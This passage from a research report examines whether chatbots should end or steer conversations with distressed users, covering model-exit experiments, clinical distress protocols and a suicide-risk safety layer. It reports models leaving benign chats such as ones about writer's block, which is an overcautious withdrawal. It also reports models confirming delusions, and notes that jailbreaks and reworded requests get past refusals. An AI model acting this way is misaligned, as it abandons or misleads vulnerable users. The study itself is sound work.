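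- Under the prompt method, the researchers added a temporary message after each reply, calling it a well-being check. The model answered with one symbol to leave or another to continue. The researchers then removed the exchange and went on with the conversation.

The tool and the string take little compute, but the model reads about them at the start and may lose track of them in a long chat. The well-being check repeats the question at each turn, which takes more compute. In all three methods, the model was told that its answer wouldn't affect the conversation, so the experiment measured stated choices without consequences.

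The real conversations came from two collections of chats people had with OpenAI's models. WildChat contains about 410,000 conversations in English, of which the researchers used a quarter, and ShareGPT contains 95,000. Three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2b and GLM-4-32B, answered each user message after reading the conversation up to that point. They left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model, method and collection.

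A conversation counted as ended if the model left at any point, so longer conversations had more chances to count. A model with a 1% chance of leaving at each turn would leave about 18% of 20-turn conversations. This way of counting is sensible if leaving would close the chat, but a model that leaves 32% of conversations leaves at a much smaller share of individual turns.

### Correcting the raw rates

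The raw rates are probably too high, partly because the models were continuing conversations that another model had begun. To check this effect, Ensign and colleagues showed a model another model's reply to a test prompt and then asked whether it wanted to leave. This sometimes increased leaving by up to four times. GPT-4's stock refusal, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", seemed to account for some of the increase, but GPT-3.5's more varied replies had a similar effect. The researchers don't have a good explanation.

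Second, some models misunderstood the well-being check. If a user had been asking for translations, the model might translate the check too. If a user had asked for a summary but forgotten to attach the document, the model might treat the check as the missing document. Of the 8,319 WildChat cases in which Qwen seemed to choose to leave, 1,852 (22%) were mistakes of this kind. Asking Qwen to confirm its choice caught only three of these mistakes, or 166 when Qwen could reason first.

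| | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.28% | 32% |
| Divided by four | 0.07% | 8% |
| With a further 22% removed | 0.05% | 6.2% |
| Published estimate | 0.06% | 7% |

The two middle rows are simple calculations from the raw rates and are close to the published estimate. That estimate is best read as a cautious lower range, because it applies the largest correction found to every rate. The factor of four also comes from short artificial prompts, so it may not apply to long real conversations. The 22% comes from one model and one method.

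Even after correction, the highest rate is more than a hundred times the lowest. A developer who simply gave a model an exit would have little idea whether the model would leave one conversation in 1,700 or one in 14.

### Wording, order and the reasons for leaving

Small changes in how the researchers offered the exit affected the results. Some models strongly favoured whichever symbol came first in the well-being check, or whichever came last, so the researchers ran it in both orders. Their main wording also avoided the phrase "end the conversation" in case it discouraged models from leaving, but with some models and methods, the phrase made leaving more common.

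Changing the wording mostly affected how often a model left, while changing the method also affected which requests made it leave. The researchers thought the position of the question might explain this, so they moved the well-being check into the opening instructions. This produced a fourth pattern that matched none of the other three.

To compare more models, they wrote BailBench, a set of 1,630 single messages covering 163 kinds of situation in which some model had left or might leave. Of these messages, 1,460 are harmful requests. The median OpenAI model left 1.7% of the time, the median Anthropic model 2.2% and the median open model 3.9%. Because each test is a single message, BailBench doesn't include abusive users or repeated requests, the main cases for which Anthropic built its tool.

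Many of the exits in the real conversations were unrelated to danger. Models sometimes left when a user asked them to play a role, raised something disgusting or correctly pointed out a mistake. Qwen also left conversations about mental health and even writer's block, and its stated reason was that such an emotional topic was difficult to handle. Models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, but whatever the real reason, a user whose chat closed would lose the conversation.

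These exits would be false stops if a developer used them as a stopping rule, and some would affect the people they could harm most. If reversing two symbols can change whether a model leaves, its leaving is poor evidence that the conversation has become harmful. A developer could still use an exit as one signal among several, but would first have to train the model and test it on conversations in which people had marked the turn where the conversation became harmful.

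### Leaving without refusing

Models left without having refused anything in up to 13% of the real conversations, depending on the model and method.

Some of these figures are approximate because a model that calls the exit tool may write nothing else, so the researchers couldn't see whether it would have refused. To estimate how often a model left without refusing, they multiplied its chance of leaving on each prompt by its chance of not refusing, which they had measured separately without an exit. If a model leaves half the time and refuses half the time, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, but the true figure could range from 0%, if it leaves only when it would have refused, to 50%, if it leaves only when it would have answered.

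Other tests support the distinction between leaving and refusing. Two Qwen models left BailBench conversations without refusing 0% to 2% of the time normally, and up to 34% of the time with a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training. The models may have been reacting partly to the jailbreak itself, which was still in the conversation and is one of the things that make models leave. The researchers also tested versions of Qwen3-8B that others had altered to remove refusals. Leaving without refusing rose from 3% to as much as 31% with some methods, but two of the three altered models left less often when asked through the well-being check.

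Training a model to refuse therefore doesn't teach it when to leave, and a model whose refusals have been removed may still leave. This is useful because a developer could train a model to refuse a request for a dose while making it much less likely to leave the person who asked.

### Whether to leave someone in distress

People who want chatbots to be able to end conversations with users in distress argue that further replies can do harm. The Raines argue that OpenAI should have ended Adam's conversations. In the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, the open models often confirmed a user's delusion, and continuing to talk to such a model seems unlikely to help a frightened user. Ending the chat at least stops that model from adding to the delusion, even if the user then opens another chat.

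Those who want the chatbot to stay point out that a distressed person may have told nobody else. If the chat closes just after they mention suicide, they may conclude that the subject is too much even for a machine. Ensign and colleagues similarly argue that a model that leaves a conversation about embarrassing bodily functions could encourage unwarranted shame. As the first section explained, there is very little evidence on how much harm abrupt endings do. There is also little evidence that closing a chat helps.

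Clinical ethics supports arguments both for and against letting a model leave a conversation. The version of the American Psychological Association's ethics code that took effect in 2003 tells psychologists to end therapy that is harming the client, and lets them end it if the client threatens them. But to avoid abandoning the client, they should normally prepare the client first and suggest other sources of care. A therapist whose treatment was making a suicidal patient worse should stop the treatment, but not by leaving abruptly.

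A chatbot can do only part of a proper transition. It can explain what is happening and suggest people to contact, but it can't call a colleague or check that anyone answered. When Anthropic's systems detect possible suicidal thoughts, Claude's app also displays a banner, separate from the model's reply, that directs the user to crisis services, where trained people can respond by phone, text or chat. The banner would make a closed chat less of an abandonment for someone willing to use those services, but it would help much less if the user had already said she didn't want to talk to anyone else.

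The disagreement is largely about whether the chatbot's next reply will be better for the person than no reply. The answer depends on the model, so a single rule for the whole industry would probably be a mistake. It makes sense for a model that handles crises well to stay in the conversation. If a model usually confirms delusions, its developer should switch the chat to a better model, as OpenAI does with its router, or end it with a careful handover if no better model is available.

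Anthropic's exception makes sense only if Claude's replies in a crisis are good enough to justify staying in the conversation. The evidence is encouraging but incomplete. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely confirmed delusions in the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, but Claude Opus 5.5 stopped recommending outside help almost immediately in the audit by Nepal and colleagues.

Claude can also disengage from one subject without leaving the conversation. The Opus 5 prompt tells Claude to give no precise diet or exercise figures in the rest of a conversation if someone shows signs of disordered eating. If someone mentions distress and then asks about medicines or other possible means of self-harm, the prompt tells Claude to withhold the information and talk about the distress. If Claude follows this, it won't give the sleepless woman the number she wants at turn 8, 9 or 10, but it will keep talking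 with her.

Ensign and colleagues suggest two other alternatives to ending a conversation permanently. The first is a temporary block, as in Auren and Seren, apps built on Claude to support personal growth. The model chooses how long to block a user, with longer blocks for repeated or serious abuse. The second is to leave a message unanswered and reply again once the user calms down or changes the subject. Both might work well with someone who is only insulting the model. For a person in crisis, being blocked for an hour in the middle of the night could be as bad as a closed chat, and silence could be worse because it comes with no explanation.

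## The user's own tolerance for a painful subject

By turn 6 the sleepless woman had heard more about her brother's last days than she wanted to know, but she didn't want to leave. A good listener would have eased off. Researchers who interview people about abuse, violence or bereavement face the same problem, and many follow a distress protocol, a written procedure for what to do when a participant becomes upset.

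### Stop, regroup or continue

*Developing Distress Protocols for Research on Sensitive Topics* (Draucker, Martsolf and Poole, 2009) describes a distress protocol for an Ohio study in which people aged 18 to 21 talked about the dating violence they had experienced as teenagers. The researchers found no suitable model to copy, so they had to put into words what their clinically trained interviewers had been doing by judgement.

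Under the protocol, a screener telephones each volunteer before the interview and asks about severe stress, thoughts of suicide, thoughts of harming someone else, and whether taking part could put the volunteer in danger from another person. A volunteer with a long history of emotional problems who is coping from day to day goes on to an interview, but one who is distraught after a recent crisis does not.

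The interviewer watches for four signs: words or behaviour suggesting that the interview is too stressful, talk of self-harm, talk of harming someone else, and any hint that the participant would be in danger if a third person learned of the interview. The interviewer then asks follow-up questions to judge how serious the distress is. If it is what one would expect from someone talking about violence, the interviewer offers support and lets the participant "stop, regroup, or continue". If it is acute but there is no imminent danger, the interviewer recommends the participant's own therapist or the study's psychologist, offers a call the next day, and suggests getting in touch if the distress grows. If the danger is imminent, the interviewer has the participant ring a relative who can take them to an emergency room.

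Wrexham University's *Distress Protocol for Sensitive Research Template*, which adapts this protocol, calls for an earlier pause. If a participant cries, shakes, or becomes agitated or angry, the researcher stops recording, listens, gives them some time and asks whether they feel safe. The researcher then asks whether they are comfortable continuing, perhaps with different questions. If not, the researcher ends the interview and encourages the participant to contact a doctor or, with their consent, contacts one for them. The researcher also needs consent to make a follow-up call, and gives every participant a list of places to find support.

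Neither procedure ends an interview just because someone is crying. Draucker and colleagues explain that ending it at the first sign of distress may violate the participant's autonomy, as may an unrequested follow-up call. A pause is much less likely to do so because the participant can end it by continuing the interview.

Some researchers do not grade distress. The protocol in *The experiences, unmet needs and outcomes of parents of severely injured children* sets no threshold for offering support. If a parent becomes distressed at any stage, the interviewer stops the questions and gives support, and the parent decides whether to go on. Draucker and colleagues had not tested their own protocol when they published it, so the case for it rests on ethical argument and on evidence about how participants react to interviews in general.

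### How often such interviews upset people

The evidence on how research participants react to questions about painful subjects is fairly reassuring. Appollis, Lund and colleagues (2015), in *Adolescents' and adults' experiences of being surveyed about violence and abuse*, reviewed 30 studies. In the adult studies, a median of 25% of participants reported some harm, 92% some benefit and 2% regret about taking part. In the four studies of adolescents, a median of 6% reported harm, but none of those studies asked about benefit or regret. Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues (2015), in *Does it hurt to ask?*, combined results from 73,959 adults and found some immediate but not extreme distress. Distress was greater in people with a history of trauma or with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), particularly in interviews, but they too generally didn't regret taking part.

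Participants who become upset are usually willing to go on. *The Burden of Research on Trauma for Respondents* (van der Velden, Bosmans and Scherpenzeel, 2013) describes a study of 100 women with PTSD who were seeking therapy after violence. Talking about the trauma distressed 53% of them, yet 95% would have taken part in something similar again. Even if all five unwilling women were among the 53 who were distressed, the other 48 would have come back. If willingness to return is a fair sign that the session did no harm, a rule that ended the session whenever a woman was distressed would have been wrong about nine times in ten.

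It isn't a perfect sign, since people can willingly repeat something that is bad for them. However, the women who found the assessment more of a burden were more likely to complete their treatment afterwards. Draucker and colleagues quote the trauma researchers Becker-Blease and Freyd, who argue that grief, anger and fear on remembering a trauma may pass without doing damage. The distress would count as harm if it lasted, disrupted the person's life or put them in danger, and an interviewer can't judge any of these directly from tears.

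Volunteers for trauma research may also be unusually comfortable talking about trauma. Van der Velden and colleagues describe a study that reduced this bias by recruiting 236 recently abused women for research on "women's health" and telling them the real subject only when they arrived. The women's ratings were still favourable on balance.

The results are worse in some settings. *The truth project paper one* asked survivors of child sexual abuse about giving their accounts to the Truth Project. Of the 66 who answered, 26 (39%) felt at least somewhat retraumatised. Some of them thought reliving the trauma to some degree had helped, and others blamed the subject rather than the project.

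*The LifeStories project* followed up people whom the authorities had placed in Swiss care institutions as infants. The researchers arranged counselling for six participants, five of whom had just looked at archived information. Six people are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that learning something painful can be harder than telling it. This matters for chatbots because, unlike interviewers, who mostly listen, they supply information. The sleepless woman reached her limit because of what the chatbot told her.

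### Why a diagnosis doesn't reveal the limit

The evidence is mixed on whether a person's tolerance for a painful subject depends mainly on their history. If it did, a chatbot could set a limit once and keep to it. In *Maltreatment history, trauma symptoms and research reactivity among adolescents*, young people in child protection who had severe trauma symptoms found a questionnaire more distressing than the others did. But when van der Velden and colleagues studied a Dutch internet panel, symptoms did not significantly predict how unpleasant people found questions about trauma. How unpleasant they had found surveys on politics, personality and health a year earlier explained 30% of the variation. So people differ, to some extent, in how unpleasant they find being questioned about any subject.

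The form of the conversation also affects how distressing it is. Of the 100 women with PTSD, 8% were distressed by questionnaires, 19% by the clinical interview and 53% by talking about the trauma. A typed conversation could fall anywhere in that range, depending on whether it is more like filling in a form or confiding in someone.

There is less evidence on how tolerance changes from day to day, but Draucker and colleagues assumed that it does when they designed their screening. They excluded people who were acutely distressed at the time of the call, whatever their past. By the same reasoning, a chatbot can infer little about tonight from a note last month that a user couldn't bear to discuss her brother. She may now need to talk about him.

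### What a chatbot can observe

*Quantifying participant distress* (MacArthur, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple scale that interviewers used to record visible distress, such as shaking, during in-person surveys in Cambodia and Nepal. They recorded passing signs of stress as minimal, stress that forced one pause as mild, and stress that forced several pauses as severe. The team began tracking distress after pilot participants became emotional over questions nobody had expected to upset them, such as those about their control over resources.

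A text chatbot can judge how much a user can tolerate only from her words and their timing. If ten minutes pass before her next message, she may be crying, putting a child to bed or rereading the answer. An interviewer can break a silence by asking if someone is all right, but a chatbot normally writes only after the user does. A user who has had too much may simply close the window, and the chatbot cannot tell her from someone who got what she came for.

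Adding sound doesn't solve the problem. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a voice chatbot built on an OpenAI model to interview 15 students about their use of AI. The software could not reliably distinguish a pause from the end of an answer, so some students felt that it interrupted them. It was also designed to move on when people began repeating themselves, on the assumption that they had little left to add. That is sensible in an interview about AI use, but bereaved people often repeat themselves, and moving them on would be unkind.

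Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that adding a distress protocol to a chatbot's instructions would not be enough. They told the model to ask one question at a time, but 66 of its 230 turns containing questions (28.7%) included more than one. A model that doesn't follow such a simple rule may also fail to check how someone is feeling before it goes on. The researchers caution that their percentages describe one model version, and newer models may follow instructions better.

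People hide distress from human listeners too. In *Applying Trauma‐Informed Principles to Support Learner Engagement and Wellbeing*, a study of British medical education, one participant described students who "say they're fine but something bubbles up" even after a warning. Wanting to continue is similarly weak evidence that a person can tolerate the subject. The sleepless woman asked directly about her brother's last days and realized only after hearing the answer that she would rather not have known.

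Writing can make a painful subject easier to disclose. Three of the Syrian refugees interviewed for *I'm Going to Tell You Something I Never Told Anyone* preferred to write down a terrible event and have the researcher read it. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people with mental health conditions, who valued disclosing things to a chatbot at their own pace. The participants used chatbots for everyday worries and loneliness but considered them inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts. Such users already regulate what they discuss, so a chatbot that respects their pace may need to guess less often when to stop.

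### Ways for users to set a limit

OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting that makes ChatGPT more cautious about graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, content promoting unhealthy dieting or extreme beauty standards, and other sensitive or age-inappropriate material. The setting is on by default for teenagers, who can't turn it off themselves, although a parent with a linked account may be able to. Most adults can switch it on or off.

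This setting mainly limits kinds of content, so it would do little for the woman at turn 6. Nothing in the careful answer about her brother was graphic, and the list doesn't mention bereavement. The setting also has only two positions, and she might want to hear about the funeral but not the hospital. OpenAI warns that a change may apply only to new conversations, so she might have to leave her current one for it to take effect.

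*A Multilingual Virtual Guide for Self-Attachment Technique* (Law, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that guides people through 20 exercises in which they imagine caring for themselves as a child. This can stir up strong emotions in someone who had a traumatic childhood, so users can decline an exercise at any point. The chatbot then omits that exercise for the rest of the session, which lets it avoid a single subject without ending the conversation. The exercise is available again in the next session, when the user's tolerance may have changed.

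The method works easily there because the exercises are listed and the software can cross one off. A general chatbot has no list of subjects, so if the woman asked it to leave her brother's illness alone, it would have to decide whether a question about his flat, his medical bills or her own sleeping tablets counted. Law and colleagues tested their chatbot on 42 people outside a clinic for five days, but they evaluated its conversation, not the option to decline.

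During the interviews for *Lived experiences of adolescent girls following child sexual abuse*, the girls had cards marked "stop", "go" and "pause", so they could ask for a break without explaining why. A chat app could offer the same three choices as buttons beside the message box. "Pause" would keep the conversation open and move it to an easier subject. Users might still be afraid to press a button, but they wouldn't have to write a polite refusal while upset.

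### Whether warnings help

A chatbot could also warn users before giving a painful answer. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, by Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, combines the results of psychologists' tests of such warnings on readers and viewers. According to the summary of the evidence in *Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis, 2024), warnings made people feel worse before they saw the material but made no difference to how they reacted to it, whether they avoided it or how well they understood it. The German students whom Sevincer and colleagues surveyed liked warnings and believed in effects that the research had not found.

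According to Medical Xpress (2023), people don't use warnings to avoid material even when they could, and a "forbidden fruit" effect may make it more tempting. So if the chatbot had warned at turn 5 that the answer might be distressing, the woman would probably still have read it and been a little more anxious while doing so.

Some survivors who spoke to the Truth Project said that knowing what to expect helped them, and *Rethinking Sexual Trauma Research* suggests that clear advertisements may have reduced distress among its student participants. Neither study compared people who received notice with people who didn't, so the meta-analysis is better evidence about emotional effects. Advance notice is still useful in research because it lets people know what they are consenting to. A chatbot could serve that purpose better by offering a choice, such as a general answer first and details if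 the user asks for them, though the experiments on warnings don't show whether this would help.

### Ending too soon

A chatbot designed to stay within a user's tolerance can end a conversation while the user still needs it. Zhang and colleagues count premature termination among the four kinds of breakdown in their AI-led interviews. The researchers lost some data when this happened, but the loss would be much greater for someone who had just begun to describe an assault.

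Developers may miss premature endings in testing if their simulated users are too cooperative. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) examines how well simulated users expose a chatbot's failures before release, using Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. General-purpose models playing the user didn't show the negative and resistant behaviour of real people, so the researchers trained a simulator on up to 160,000 real sessions. If a simulated user thanked the chatbot and left when it ended a conversation early, the ending would look like a success, even though a real user might object that she hadn't finished.

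### Inferring a limit or asking for one

A developer can have the chatbot infer when a user wants to stop, or have it ask. Inference doesn't burden the user with questions, and it can help people who wouldn't speak up. But the signs that someone has had enough are weak, and a chatbot that mistakes sadness for overload will keep steering grieving people away from talking about their loss. Users may also resent a chatbot that decides what they can bear.

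Asking users respects their judgement and follows the protocols more closely. The objections are that people may say they are fine when they aren't, that a question about distress may cause distress, and that asking makes users responsible for their own protection. Participants in the medical education study raised this last objection to warnings, and Purohit and Heuer raise a similar one about people having to manage their own safety with chatbots.

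The better choice depends on how sure the chatbot is and how honestly people answer. Let q be the probability that the user has reached her limit. As an invented example, suppose that continuing past the limit costs 10, dropping a subject she still wants costs 5, and asking costs 1 because it interrupts her. The expected costs are:

- continuing: 10q
- dropping the subject: 5(1 − q)
- asking, if she answers truthfully: 1

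Asking has the lowest expected loss when q, the probability that the user has reached their limit, is between 0.1 and 0.8, which covers most uncertain cases. If 30% of people who have reached their limit say they are fine, the expected loss from asking rises to 1 + 3q, and asking is the best choice only when q is between about 0.14 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the chatbot should leave the subject without asking.

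The chatbot can also reduce the harm of leaving the subject unnecessarily. If it gives less detail and mentions that the user can have the rest whenever she likes, a wrong guess might carry a penalty of 2 instead of 5. With the same 30% hiding their distress, asking is then the best choice only between about 0.14 and 0.2, and above 0.2 easing off is better. Easing off was better at turn 6, where the woman had already said that she hadn't wanted to know so much, so asking whether she was all right with the subject would have been slightly obtuse.

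A chatbot should give more weight to a user's request to stop discussing a painful subject than to her request to continue. If she asks it to stop, it can nearly always comply, and she can change her mind later. If she asks it to go on, it should usually do so but keep paying attention, because she may be hiding distress or may not know what is coming. Her permission also doesn't determine what the chatbot should do if she may be in danger. Under Draucker and colleagues' screening rules, distressed volunteers choose which help to accept, but if the danger is imminent, the screener acts whether or not they agree.

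## A safety layer that changes the reply when risk is confirmed

For a chatbot to act on imminent danger as Draucker and colleagues' screeners do, a system has to detect the danger and then change the chatbot's reply. Many safety systems only flag the message or show a banner, while the model replies as before. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, published by Areias, Botelho and colleagues in July 2026, describes a safety layer that attempts both steps. Nearly all of these researchers work for Sword Health, a digital health company. The layer sits outside the chatbot, so a developer can add it to an existing model without retraining.

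### One message through three stages

At turn 7, the woman who can't sleep writes that some nights she would be glad not to wake up. Nobody has run her conversation through the system, but its published rules show roughly what would happen.

A classifier first reads her message along with all the earlier turns and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others. It is a small language model trained by a method that Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) developed at the same company and describe in *MindGuard*. They had GLM-4.6 play patients and two other models play the therapist, then used GLM-4.6 to label the patients' 5,812 messages. "I'm drowning in work" counts as safe, as does a past trauma with no sign of present risk. Passive ideation, a wish to be dead without a plan, can also count as safe if the person has strong protection, such as close family. The woman has mentioned no such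 protection, so the classifier would probably flag her message. Its developers tuned it to miss as little risk as possible, accepting some false flags.

A flagged message goes to a second check, the pass-gate, where GPT-5-chat assesses whether the danger is current. It typically removes flags from figures of speech, academic discussion and accounts of the past. For passive ideation, its policy is to seek clarification before deciding whether to escalate. The pass-gate can't recover a message that the classifier missed, because it only sees flagged messages.

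How much the pass-gate helps depends on the kind of text. On Aegis 2.0, a public set of single prompts that people wrote, it cut the share of safe messages flagged from 10.0% to 1.6%. On CRADLE Bench, a set of Reddit posts about mental health that more closely resemble what the woman wrote, it cut that share only from 7.5% to 5.9%. Sensitivity fell by about one percentage point on both sets.

In the third stage, the system adds a clinical protocol to the chatbot's instructions before it replies. Under the self-harm protocol, the chatbot should acknowledge the disclosure with empathy, name the safety concern, and point to a crisis line if danger is imminent. If the signal is ambiguous, the chatbot should ask first. It should then continue the conversation. With these instructions, the chatbot would probably ask her at turn 7, directly and kindly, whether she is thinking of killing herself.

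The system keeps a temporary record that it has escalated, so the guidance still applies at turn 8 without the same script restarting. The fictional character at turn 9 shouldn't cause the pass-gate to misclassify the question, because it evaluates hypothetical questions in the context of the conversation. But the published protocol doesn't mention withholding dosage information, so refusing to give it still depends on the underlying model. Jamil and Schmitt found that rewording a request can easily get around such refusals.

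### Detection in simulated conversations

To test the layer, Areias and colleagues turned narratives from CRADLE Bench into 200 simulated patients, drawing equally on safe, self-harm and harm-to-others cases. A language model played each patient and chose when to end the conversation. The patients talked to GPT-5-chat and to Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, with and without the layer. Paired conversations shared the same history up to the first confirmed escalation, which makes the comparison fairly well controlled.

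This produced 662 conversations. Five psychologists labelled the user's messages without knowing whether the layer was on, and either three or all five of them rated each conversation. A conversation counted as risky if any psychologist marked any of its messages as risky, and 499 conversations met this criterion.

The researchers scored detection on the 400 conversations with the layer on. It flagged 92% of the risky conversations (a sensitivity of 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.95) and left 85% of the safe ones unflagged (a specificity of 0.85, interval 0.78 to 0.91). It caught only 57% of the risky individual messages. The conversation score is higher because a conversation counts as fully detected even if the layer misses turn 7 and catches turn 8. Keeping the protocol in force after the first flag should limit the harm from later misses, but not from misses before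 that flag.

Detection didn't measurably decline as conversations grew:

| Turns | Conversations | Risky conversations flagged | Safe conversations left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 109 | 91% | 85% |
| 11 to 18 | 244 | 92% | 86% |
| 19 or more | 47 | 93% | 83% |

This is encouraging, given how many chatbots get worse over a conversation, but the group of longest conversations is small. The interval for its last figure runs from 57% to 95%, so a serious decline is still possible. The test also excluded conversations of 50 turns or more and didn't follow users across chats, which a system would have to do in cases like Adam Raine's.

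### Better replies to people at risk

When a conversation contained risk, the psychologists also rated how the chatbot responded. The percentages below come from a statistical model that accounts for differences between raters.

| Response to risk | GPT-5-chat alone | With layer | Qwen3.5-27B alone | With layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | 62.9% | 88.5% | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Too weak | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
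| None | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Excessive | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |

The gains are large, but their exact size is uncertain. For GPT-5-chat, the layer could plausibly have improved proper escalation by anywhere from 7 to 50 percentage points. Nearly all of the improvement came from strengthening weak replies, such as those that listed general resources or returned to ordinary conversation too soon. Even without the layer, the models rarely failed to respond at all. They usually detected that something was wrong but handled it badly, as in the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues.

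If so, a developer might get much of the benefit by always keeping the protocol in the chatbot's instructions, with no detector. Areias and colleagues didn't test that, so we can't tell how much the detection contributed. Qwen's result also depended on a proprietary model, because GPT-5-chat was the pass-gate for both chatbots. A clinic that chose Qwen to avoid paying for a commercial model would have to test a different pass-gate.

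The small increases in excessive escalation could be due to chance. More importantly, the psychologists rated escalation only in conversations where they had found risk. When the layer wrongly flagged a safe conversation, nobody scored whether the user got a tactful question or an alarming instruction to ring the emergency services. In ordinary use, most of the conversations the layer changed would be wrongly flagged ones, as calculated below.

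The psychologists also rated how well the chatbot kept its rapport with the user. Qwen improved somewhat and GPT-5-chat showed no clear change. But a chatbot that missed the risk receives the lowest score on this scale, so the rapport ratings partly measure the same thing as the escalation ratings.

The use of simulated patients is a serious limitation. Real people in a crisis can be less coherent than a language model playing one. GPT-5-chat also wrote the patients' backstories, in addition to being both a test subject and the pass-gate, so the patients' way of expressing distress may have been unusually easy for it to recognise.

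The researchers also have an interest in the result. Nine of the ten authors work for Sword Health, which promotes its own mental health AI, Mind, and the tenth has received an adviser's fee from the company. However, they recruited the psychologists from outside, paid them by the hour and published the labelled conversations so others can check the ratings.

### Disagreement over where risk begins

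The psychologists agreed fairly well on whether a conversation was risky and less well on when it became so. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.79 for whole conversations and 0.60 for single messages. In most transcripts they chose the same first risky turn, and in the rest their choices were 1.97 turns apart on average.

One psychologist might put the woman's onset at turn 7, while another might wait for the story at turn 9. A chatbot can do harm within those two turns. The conversations averaged only 14 turns, and in Jamil and Schmitt's experiment, most of the refusals that failed did so after one more message.

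Simple percentages hide this uncertainty. The three psychologists who labelled the *MindGuard* test conversations agreed unanimously on 94.4% of messages, but their alpha was only 0.57. Farinhas and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of risky messages, which made up 3.7% of the total. Three people who each marked 3.7% of messages as risky at random would still be unanimous about 89% of the time, because they would mark nearly everything safe.

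On average, the Sword classifier first flagged risk 1.90 turns away from the first psychologist to do so, and Areias and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to be late. This figure isn't comparable with the 1.97 for psychologists, so it doesn't show that the classifier is about as good as an expert. The 1.97 covers only transcripts on which psychologists disagreed, while the 1.90 seems to cover all those in which both the classifier and a psychologist found risk. On the other hand, the classifier was compared with the most cautious of three to five psychologists, so it looks slower than it would beside a typical one.

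Counting a conversation as risky if any one psychologist marks it is a sensible precaution where a missed case could lead to a death. The rule also affects the scores, because a conversation with five raters has more chances to count as risky than one with three, and the layer's flag counts as correct even if only one rater supports it. Under a majority vote, some of those flags would count as false, and the layer's specificity would probably be lower.

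More careful labelling may not remove the disagreement. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies on mental health. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 researchers usually want, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that their priorities were consistent but incompatible. One approach put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and a third put cultural context first. The psychiatrists rated replies rather than onset turns, but the same priorities would presumably affect timing, with a clinician who puts safety first stepping in earlier than one who fears losing the patient. If one chose turn 5 and the other chose turn 9, averaging their labels would give turn 7, which neither considered right.

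One way around this is to have experts label the latest turn by which a chatbot should intervene. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) mentions earlier research that did this. Clinicians may agree on that deadline even if they disagree about when concern becomes reasonable.

### Fifteen risky conversations in ten thousand

In Sword's test, 92% of the conversations that the layer flagged were truly risky. That figure would collapse in ordinary use, because most of the test conversations were risky and most ordinary ones are not. Suppose that 15 of every 10,000 conversations are risky, borrowing the 0.15% that OpenAI estimates for weekly users. At the test's rates, the layer would produce:

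- 15 × 0.92 ≈ 14 true flags
- 9,985 × 0.15 ≈ 1,498 false flags

Fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be right. A flag multiplies the odds of risk by about six (0.92/0.15), but the stopping rule in the first section needed a factor of about 35 to reach even a 5% threshold.

Specificity in real use may well be higher. The safe patients in the test came from mental health narratives, and the researchers included them to see whether the layer would raise false alarms. Everyday conversations are more often about topics like recipes or spreadsheets. If nine in ten safe conversations were about such topics and never triggered a flag, and the layer wrongly flagged 15% of the rest, its overall specificity would be 98.5% and the 1,498 false flags would fall to about 150.

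Tests on other texts give some evidence for this. With both stages running, the layer's specificity was 0.94 on the Reddit posts and 0.98 on the Aegis prompts. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of them. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model acting as judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. Its specificity was 99.2%, but five of its eleven flags were wrong.

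The next table applies each pair of rates to the same 10,000 conversations.

| Source of the rates | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword layer, simulated conversations | 0.85 | 14 | 1,498 | 0.9% |
| Sword layer, Reddit posts | 0.94 | 13 | 599 | 2% |
| Sword layer, Aegis prompts | 0.98 | 13 | 200 | 6% |
| Ash judge, real conversations | 0.992 | 15 | 84 | 15% |

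The lower rows are rough estimates. The middle two are based on single messages, and a detector has many more chances to raise a false alarm in a long conversation. The last row comes from a different detector and includes only six risky cases, so that detector's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Still, false flags outnumber true ones by more than five to one in every row.

Human reviewers can't easily handle that many errors. Stamatis and colleagues ran their judge four times on each conversation. At first, they sent clinicians any conversation that the judge flagged at least once and Ash's own classifier had not flagged. The clinicians read 276 of the first 10,000 conversations, and 231 of those contained no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The clinicians couldn't keep up, so for the next batch the company required three flags out of four. Basing the threshold on the hours available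 is understandable, but it doesn't account for the harm a missed case could do.

### A mild response before a drastic one

Some systems respond to a flag by ending the conversation. When *Mind Companion* (2026), a design for a therapy chatbot with an animated character, detects a crisis, it immediately ends the conversation and shows emergency numbers. *MindGuard* warns that disengaging from someone in distress can itself be a safety failure. With Sword's error rates and ordinary traffic, *Mind Companion*'s rule would end 14 risky conversations and 1,498 safe ones.

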